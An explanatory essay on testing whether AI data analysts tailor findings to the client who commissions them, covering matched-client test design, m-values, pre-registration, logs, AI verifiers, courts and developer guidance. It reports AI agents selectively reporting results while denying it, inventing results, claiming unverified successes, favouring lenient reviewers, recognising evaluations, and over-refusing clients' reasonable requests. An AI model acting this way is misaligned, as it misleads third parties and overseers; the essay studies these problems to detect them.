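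| Stopping | How many models the analyst fitted after its first result | Searches end sooner after results the client would like |
| Result chosen | Where the headline ranks among all the results | The headline sits further towards the client's side than the typical result |
| Verdict | The final sentence, and any decision rule in the plan | Similar estimates lead to different verdicts |
| Omissions | Choices and results that appear in the code but not in the report | Unwelcome results go missing for one client |

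The software should save these files automatically, because an agent's account of its own search is unreliable. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents were sometimes highly selective about results while claiming that they had not been. The tester should also let the analyst decide when to stop. Miao and colleagues required exactly 100 specifications from each agent, which gave them excellent logs but prevented them from seeing whether a belief changed how long an agent searched.

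Omissions take the most work to find. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to match each decision in an analyst's code with the sentence in the report that mentions it. The paper calls a decision silent if no sentence mentions it. The system builds its list of decisions from the code because a checklist written in advance misses too much. The paper notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the checklist in use, and that one of these choices changed a conclusion.

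### Scoring without knowing the client

Whoever scores the reports should not know which client each was for, because a scorer who expects the association's analysts to find job losses may read an ambiguous sentence that way. Allen and Peterson removed the model's name, the prompt type, file paths and telltale formatting from each response. They then had GPT-5.2 extract the estimates, their significance and the main features of the method. A research assistant, who also didn't know which model or prompt type was used, coded 46 responses by hand. The two sets of estimates agreed to within one percentage point in more than 97 percent of cases, and the judgements of significance agreed in about 95 percent.

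The text of a commissioned study may reveal the client ("your members will want to know"), so the tester has to remove such phrases as well. But a client can also influence the wording, so a second scorer should rate the tone of the full text. Balani and Panda scored factual errors and slanted language separately, and gave the judge the correct interpretation, which the analyst never saw. A tester can supply that interpretation only when they know the right answer.

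Code can check some fields without a judge. In just under 1 percent of Bertran and colleagues' runs, the analyst declared support for a hypothesis when its estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. Their AI auditor did not catch these errors consistently, but a few lines of code did, by comparing the sign of each estimate with the predicted direction.

Testers should be careful about discarding invalid analyses, because pressure from a client may make an analyst produce more of them, and discarding them would then hide part of the effect, just as police records omit people whom officers never stopped. Bertran and colleagues sensibly report results both for all runs and for the valid ones.

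### Why a single run per client proves nothing

One run per client is not enough to show tailoring, because an AI analyst's findings can differ between runs by chance. Suppose a journalist sends the payroll file to an analyst twice, once as the association and once as the union, and publishes the difference. If the analyst ignores who the client is but finds job losses in half of its runs, there is a one in four chance that it will report job losses to the association and not to the union, which would look exactly like tailoring.

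Variation between identical runs is common even on routine work. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models twelve years of records on public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine the files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. The task had no client, and the instructions named the regression. Cui and Alexander ran 48 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature (which controls how often a model picks less likely words) ten times each.

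The estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few produced results that could be taken as significant. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's output nearly repeatable, did not guarantee identical results. Much of the variation came from decisions made before the regression, such as how to order tied records or whether to keep rows with no department.

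These models wrote their code in one attempt and could not inspect the output, so current agents might vary less, or they might vary more because they have more decisions to make. The estimates also tended to cluster, so a tester should plot the individual estimates as well as average them. A client may change how often an analyst chooses one approach over another, and the average could then fall between clusters, where there are no runs.

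### How many runs are enough

Suppose an analyst finds that the wage rise reduced employment in 60 percent of runs for the association and 40 percent for the union. The number of runs needed for each client is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of detecting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04 = 94.2, so the tester needs 95 runs per client.

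| True support rates | Runs per client |
|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 55% and 45% | 389 |

With 30 runs per client, roughly what Allen and Peterson used for most models, a test has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 34 points or more. That is enough to catch an analyst that obeys a demand, but probably not one that tailors its findings slightly to the client.

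Comparing estimates can take fewer runs than comparing verdicts. If the estimates vary as much as in the invented payroll runs (a standard deviation of about 0.8 points), 41 runs per client would be enough to detect a half-point gap between the clients' average estimates.

The full design has ten groups for each kind of data, eight for the two clients at four strengths of cue and two for comparison. With three kinds of data and 95 runs per group, that makes 2,850 runs, or about $4,800 at the price Miao and colleagues paid. The design also produces twelve comparisons between the association and the union. Even if the analyst didn't tailor its findings, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the comparisons were independent. The tester can name one main comparison in advance, or divide the 5 percent significance threshold by twelve, which raises the requirement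 to about 165 runs per client.

Testing only the strongest cue would save money, but it would miss analysts like Asher and colleagues' agents, which refused only the blunt requests.

Each run needs a new session, so that nothing carries over from the previous client. The runs for different clients should also be mixed in random order. If all the association's runs came first and the developer then updated the model, differences caused by the update could look like tailoring.

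### The m-value

A legislator usually has just one report and no way to rerun the AI analyst. Miao and colleagues proposed the m-value, which measures how unusual a single reported result is among the results that other acceptable analyses of the same data would give. It differs from a p-value, which concerns how much a result might change with new data and the same analysis.

If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random, then

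*m* = 2 × the smaller of Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) and Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)

The doubling puts it on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. Suppose 20 acceptable specifications of the payroll question give these percentage changes in employment:

−4.0, −3.1, −2.6, −2.3, −2.0, −1.8, −1.6, −1.4, −1.2, −1.1, −0.9, −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1

If the association's report gives −2.6, three of the 20 results are at least that low, so *m* = 2 × 3/20 = 0.30, which is unremarkable. A report of −4.0 has an m-value of 0.10, and a report of −1.1, in the middle of the list, has an m-value of 1. With only 20 results, the m-value can't be lower than 0.10, so the list must be much longer for the m-value to be useful.

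Miao and colleagues took the 4,392 reviewed specifications from their immigration experiment, which had cost about $100 in total, and used z-statistics to compare them with 897 results that 42 human teams had reported from the same survey. If the human results had been typical of these specifications, 5 percent would have had m-values below 0.05 and 1 percent below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5 percent and 1.8 percent. Among the statistically significant human results, 40 percent had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents' significant results.

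Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. It may be, but they directly show only that the human results have a different distribution from the agents'. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, and only the agents' specifications went through criticism, repair and review. A team that treated people in the same country as independent observations would also overstate its precision and get a very large z-statistic without selectively reporting anything.

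### Where the m-value can mislead

The m-value depends on how the list was compiled. If the association's analyst added ten minor variants of its steepest model, all with losses slightly above 4 percent, the m-value of −4.0 would rise from 0.10 to 0.73 with no change to the data or the report. Gunsilius and colleagues make the same point about Miao and colleagues' prompts, noting that adding an extremely anti-immigration analyst would make anti-immigration results look more ordinary. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and state that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared list.

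They did check one source of variation by rebuilding the list with a different company's model. The two lists agreed on whether a human result had an m-value below 0.05 in 93 percent of cases. Most results were above 0.05 on both lists, so agreement would have been high even by chance. If each list had flagged 13.5 percent of results at random, they would have agreed 77 percent of the time. The new list was also built with the same general method, so the check is little evidence of what a different set of prompts would do.

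Some statisticians avoid treating such lists as random samples. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explicitly makes no assumption that specifications come from a larger population, or that the share giving a certain result is a probability. On that view, the association's −2.6 is the third-lowest result on the list, and the 0.30 adds no information. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) also warns that including many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect.

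A correct result can also be extreme. Suppose 18 of the 20 payroll specifications make the mistake of controlling for staff turnover, which the wage rise itself changes, and this hides some of the job losses. The other two give −4.0 and −3.1, so the better analyses have the two lowest m-values on that side of the list. Something similar could happen with Allen and Peterson's simulated hospitals, where an analyst who allowed for the gradual price rises would get a more accurate result that differed more from everyone else's.

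For these reasons, a small m-value is a reason to ask how the analyst arrived at its result, but it isn't evidence that the result is wrong. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that it isn't evidence of an effect either. A small m-value can't identify tailoring by itself, because an analyst that always reports its most significant result will have small m-values for every client.

The m-value is more useful within this test than on its own. The tester can build the list from the results reported in the no-client runs, then look up each result reported to the association or the union in that list. If the analyst is even-handed, about 5 percent of each client's results should have m-values below 0.05. If 20 percent of the association's results fall below 0.05, nearly all of them on the job-loss side, and the union's low m-values cluster on the other side, the clients are the likely cause. This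 method also avoids comparing headline results with discarded ones, since the list contains only results an analyst chose to report.

### What a pass leaves open

A test can find no gap between clients even when one exists. If an analyst supported the claim equally often for two clients, in about half of 95 runs each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would still extend 14 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 10 points in either direction takes about 193 runs per client. A developer that advertises a passing result should report the interval.

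Real clients also rarely stop at one message. The association might reply that the estimate looks too small, ask for another comparison group, and mention the hearing next week. *SPINE* (2026) reports that tests of sycophancy have mostly used single questions or short exchanges. Its own benchmark uses conversations of up to 25 turns, in which each challenge responds to the model's last answer. Results from one message may not carry over to such conversations. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that accept images, found that an appeal to authority swayed models more than an appeal to what other people thought when the pressure came in a single message, but less when the pressure was repeated. More turns don't always increase sycophancy. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's average rate of sycophantic reasoning was 37 percent with one message and 11 percent with several.

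A payroll test could include scripted second and third messages that are identical for both clients except for the direction of the complaint. Some runs would instead get a neutral request to check the work, to separate the effect of the complaint from the effect of simply asking again.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance in all six models examined. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this could bias a test in either direction, because a model might behave well when it thinks someone is watching, or badly when it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the first case, a test with a fictional union might miss tailoring that would occur with a real one.

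How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. But the two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, and suspicion did not appear to change outcomes systematically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

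A tester can check the logs for signs that the analyst suspected a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a scoring guide for this, which counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" as well as confident ones. The check will miss an analyst that suspects a test but doesn't write it down. The best protection is probably to make the task look like ordinary work by copying the wording, untidy attachments and irrelevant background of real commissions.

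## Safeguards for commissioned AI analysis

Running a test hundreds of times shows how an AI analyst tends to behave, but a legislator with a single payroll report needs protection against tailoring in that report. Most safeguards block only one or two of the ways to tailor findings, so a determined client can often use another.

### A plan before the data

Fixing the estimand stops an analyst from switching between hours and headcount. A written specification and decision rule leave the analyst fewer choices after producing the estimates, though narrowing the choices only partly closed the gap in Yang's vaccine experiment.

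Medicine has striking evidence that setting a plan in advance changes findings. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Ordinary care for the comparison groups may also have improved over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

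Registering a study in vague terms achieves little. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) studied 15,992 test results from economics experiments and found that registration alone did not noticeably reduce p-hacking, but registration with a detailed analysis plan did. Researchers also depart from their plans. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered outcomes, they found discrepancies in 58.

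An analysis plan helps most when somebody compares it with the report, because AI agents can depart even from plans they wrote themselves. Before seeing any results, the agent in one study in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) wrote a rule for qualifying its main result. Control tests with scrambled inputs then produced changes as large as the real inputs did, but the agent's abstract presented the effect without applying the rule. Another agent's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. A reviewer caught both problems, and the agents rewrote the abstracts.

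The easiest way for a client to get around an analysis plan is to write it after looking at the data. The restaurant association owns its payroll files, so it could run fifty private analyses and register the one it liked best. One remedy is to write the plan before the data exist. David Neumark did this for the American minimum wage rises of 1996 and 1997, committing to a detailed set of analyses before he looked at the data. In his 2001 article, he reported few significant effects but judged the evidence most consistent with job losses among younger, less-skilled workers. For data that already exist, someone other than the client has to hold the files until the plan is final.

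### Hiding the client from the analyst

An intermediary, such as a legislature's research office, could pass on the files and the question without revealing who the client is or what result they want. This would remove cues that might affect any later stage, from the choice of comparison group to the tone of the last paragraph. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. The 2026 experiments show that goal cues change many analysts' findings, so removing the cues should prevent that.

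A client might even gain from blinding. In a 2012 experiment by Christopher Robertson and David Yokum, mock jurors found experts more credible if the experts had not known which side they were working for, and were more likely to decide for the side that used a blinded expert.

But a client can reveal its interest without giving its name. It might ask whether the rise "destroyed" jobs, or attach last year's favourable report. An intermediary can rewrite the question and remove the report, but it can't know which restaurants the association left out of the files. The association could also order several blind analyses and publish only one, unless the intermediary keeps a public list of commissions.

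### Complete logs and a shared brief

Logs show how long the analyst searched, when it stopped and what it left out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none was verified. The problem stopped only when the software required verification before accepting a claim. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some analysts wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, which is one reason the auditor read full transcripts.

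EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 polished, AI-written papers. It presents the result as a warning about checking only the final text.

Detailed records are feasible on a large scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents recorded the output file behind each of the 1.92 million figures in their studies. A similar record for a payroll study would show that the −4.0 came from a real calculation, but not that the calculation was sensible. It also might not list what the analyst ignored. Scientists in EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) feared that agents would retrieve only studies supporting a favoured idea, and the researchers who ran the study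 wanted to know which sources an agent had omitted.

A client can defeat a log by starting it late. The client can try specifications in private, choose the one it wants, and then order a new run with that specification in the prompt. The log will look exemplary because it covers only the final run.

A shared brief makes it harder for a client to influence an AI analyst's findings. Two opposing clients agree on one prompt and one set of files, and each gives them to its own analyst. If the reports then differ by more than chance would explain, the wording of the brief can't be the reason. English civil courts have a similar arrangement, the single joint expert, in which each side must send the other a copy of any instructions it gives. Nobody appears to have tested shared briefs with AI analysts. A client could still influence the analyst through the software's standing instructions or its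 memory of earlier conversations, so an intermediary should run both analysts from accounts that have neither.

### Publishing all the results and prompts

If the association had to publish every run, readers would see that −4.0 was the most extreme of its five invented results, but they would not see the tailoring, because all five came from the association's prompt. Readers therefore need both the prompts and the results, which Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing. Even then, a client can pad the list of runs with near-copies of a favourable model.

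In Matter of Weber, a New York trust case decided in 2024, a damages expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what prompts he had used. The judge ran a similar calculation in Copilot on several court computers and got slightly different answers. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can examine its reliability.

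Voluntary disclosure seems patchy. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used language models to read the acknowledgments of 11,718 economics working papers. The share in which authors disclosed using AI rose from zero to about one in twenty. In Anthropic's October survey, 40 percent of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents. The two figures cover different people, and papers appear long after the work on them begins, so the gap doesn't measure how many researchers hide their AI use. Wallsten sets a good example in his own acknowledgment by stating that Claude carried out the study under his direction and that ChatGPT ran an independent replication.

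Clients can also choose which prompts to disclose, and the law may protect that choice. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a lawsuit brought by authors, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that their lawyers' unused prompts were protected legal work. The authors had to hand over only the prompts and outputs behind the examples in their complaint.

### Can other AI systems check the work?

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich, whose papers Scott Cunningham had examined for p-hacking, generated 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026. Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott of APE then checked them with an AI verifier. All of the papers contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, sometimes bad enough to invalidate the main result, according to an Economist article that Cowen quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026).

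The Economist also worked with Refine, a company that sells AI checks of research, to examine 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals. One in ten had a grave error. The rate for AI-written papers was eight times as high, but The Economist warned that the two exercises, which differed in almost every respect, were not directly comparable.

| | AI-written papers | Journal papers |
|---|---|---|
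| Sample | The project's first 1,000 papers | 100 chosen at random from those accepted in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Earlier screening | No human review of the whole set | Editors and referees had accepted every paper |
| Checker | An AI verifier | Several AI models, then a human check for serious errors |
| What counted | At least one "severe" error | At least one "grave" error |
| Result | 84 percent | 10 percent |

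The human check alone could make a large difference by removing many false alarms. Refine's exercise flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. If a checker raised 42 issues about a sound paper and had a 1 percent chance of wrongly calling each one grave, it would report at least one grave issue 34 percent of the time.

The journal papers had also been through harsh selection, whereas the AI papers were closer to first drafts. Some of the journal papers may already have been checked with Refine, the same tool. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reported in March that several of the top five journals were experimenting with it. If authors had already fixed the problems it found, a second check would find fewer. A fair comparison would use one checker on human and AI papers from the same stage and field, with the authors' identities hidden. Still, 842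 in 1,000 is a good reason not to base policy on an unreviewed AI paper.

AI verifiers have improved quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on papers with known errors. Early reasoning models caught about 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best caught five in six, and in July one caught 99 percent when each paper contained a single error. Detection got worse when a paper contained several errors, and the verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a human could skip the review.

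In checks for tailoring, the kind of error a reviewer misses matters more than the number. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. A tailored report may contain no false statements and only leave out a comparison group, so the same systems would probably struggle to catch it.

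How often an AI checker raises false alarms seems to depend on what it is asked to judge, since a mismatch between a paper's text and its code is much easier to confirm than an overstatement. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined a widely shared AI audit that claimed 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. A specialist who looked at a few found that one "error" was a slightly generous but defensible description of how well simulations matched observations. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) compared machine-learning papers with their code. Researchers judged only 1.7 percent of 120 sampled findings incorrect, or 10 percent if they included trivial ones.

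Rerunning published work now takes little effort too. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) processed the files of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, though not every discrepancy changes a finding.

A stricter check is to give a new analyst the data and a description of the method but not the original result. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents for 48 social science papers and largely recovered the published findings. Failures came partly from the agents and partly from papers that described their methods too vaguely. This check would catch a payroll report that omitted a choice affecting its estimate, but not a fully described specification that the analyst had chosen to please the association.

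Whoever commissions an AI audit of research can also tailor the audit. The website *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* presents an AI audit of 138 papers by two economists known for their work on inequality and wealth taxes. It reports that 97 percent of the more serious errors with a clear direction overstated the papers' claims. But the audit graded errors by how far they undermined each paper's main claim, so errors that understated the claims were less likely to count as serious. It also didn't compare these papers with papers by the economists' opponents. Individual findings may well be right, but the 97 percent figure is weak evidence of unusual bias.

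A client could quote the most favorable reviewer, as two AI research agents did in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Both gave too much weight to one external AI reviewer's lenient verdict and cited it in their final reports, although other reviewers were far more critical.

### Contracts and journals

A contractual right to publish stops a client from suppressing an unwelcome report, as the European Commission did for two years with the Ecorys piracy study. A drug company paid the pharmacologist Betty Dong to compare its thyroid medicine with cheaper versions, under a contract that required the company's written consent to publish. She found the medicines equivalent, but the company blocked her article in 1995, and it did not appear until 1997.

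Sponsors often control publication. In 2016 Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues examined 456 protocols for industry-sponsored trials that mentioned publication rights, and 86 percent let the company review or reject manuscripts. An AI analyst can't hold a right to publish, so the contract has to give that right to a supervising economist or an intermediary. A client that runs the software itself avoids this problem.

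Journals can require authors to disclose funders, competing interests and AI use. These rules help readers discount a finding, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues showed how often authors leave out their ties to technology companies. The association that commissioned the research can also avoid the rules by sending its report to the legislature instead of submitting it to a journal.

### Experts and machines in court

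Courts have more experience than journals with analysts hired by one side. In England and Wales, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever pays. The expert's report must state the substance of all material instructions and, where opinions differ, summarise the range of opinion. These two disclosure requirements resemble publishing the prompts given to an AI assistant and the distribution of its results.

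An expert's duty can counter only the influences the expert notices. The forensic psychologists in Murrie and Boccaccini's research mostly thought allegiance affected other people rather than themselves, and the economists who followed Claude Code's leanings rarely mentioned it when they explained their choices. An expert could therefore sincerely sign a declaration of independence while relying on a tailored AI analysis.

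Joint questioning tackles this more directly. The opposing experts first list what they agree and disagree about, then give evidence side by side, answering the judge and sometimes questioning each other. Australian courts developed the practice, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. In a payroll case, it would quickly reveal that one expert had counted hours and the other headcount. A 2016 review for England's Civil Justice Council found that judges largely favoured the method, but their approval does not show that it makes findings more accurate. Joint questioning would also miss an error that both experts had taken from the same model.

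American federal judges can instead appoint their own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, so the client doesn't choose the analyst. They rarely do. In a survey that Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging published in 1993, about 80 percent of federal judges had never appointed one. Even with a court-appointed expert, the parties would still supply much of the data.

In 2026, the Federal Rules of Evidence had no provision in force for machine-generated evidence. A judicial committee had proposed one, Rule 707, and public comment on it closed in February 2026. When a party offers a machine's output without an expert, the proposed rule would apply the tests already used for expert testimony: enough data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Given the remaining steps in federal rulemaking,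 the rule could not normally take effect before December 2027.

The proposal would stop the association from submitting an AI payroll analysis without anyone to take responsibility for it. But the association could hire an economist to adopt the analysis, and the ordinary rule for experts would then apply. Neither rule requires a party to show that the same software would have given its opponent the same answer. A judge could ask for that evidence when assessing reliability, and the matched-client test would provide it.

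### What developers tell their models

Only developers can make an AI analyst less responsive to cues before any client uses it. OpenAI publishes its instructions for its models in the Model Spec, which it revises often. In the 2025 editions, it told models to take an objective point of view and not to steer users through selective emphasis or omission. It also stated that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question, which nearly bans tailoring when there is one clear answer.

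Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should give honest opinions even when people would prefer something else, be open about what it did and how confident it is, and not deceive third parties on behalf of those it works for. A legislator who reads a commissioned study is such a third party.

Both companies also want their models to serve the people who use them, and both allow one-sided persuasive writing on request. This causes no conflict if the union asks for a brief and labels it as one, but it does if a client asks for "the strongest defensible analysis" and plans to present it as a neutral study. The model may not know about the plan, and the client can delete any label the model adds. Models also may not follow the guidance they are given. In Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration experiment, an instruction to select supportive results was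 enough to change most of Claude Code's verdicts.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), Li and Shi tested 13 models on PrincipalBench, a loyalty benchmark of 75 tasks. The model in each task represents one person while talking to another with opposing interests. For example, an agent selling a used car for $15,000 must not reveal that the owner would accept $12,000. An agent can fail by leaking a secret or giving in to pressure, but also by refusing its own client's reasonable requests.

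Nine models failed in less than 20 percent of trials on the core tasks. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing too much. Those three leaked secrets in only 3 percent of conversations, versus 12 percent for the nine, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them as the most loyal. Li and Shi could reduce leaks with extra instructions or training, but refusals tended to rise. They argue that this trade-off is structural, though they tested only a few methods. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers.

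PrincipalBench doesn't measure whether an agent reports findings honestly, and a high score could even be a warning sign for a commissioned study. Suppose the association tells its analyst to keep earlier runs confidential, and a legislator's assistant then asks the analyst whether other comparison groups produced smaller estimates of job losses. An agent trained to protect whatever its client wants hidden would decline to answer. A car owner pays for that secrecy in a sale, but in research it conceals evidence the legislator needs. Developers could let an analyst keep a client's business secrets, such as which restaurants it plans to close, but not results that bear on a finding the client has published.
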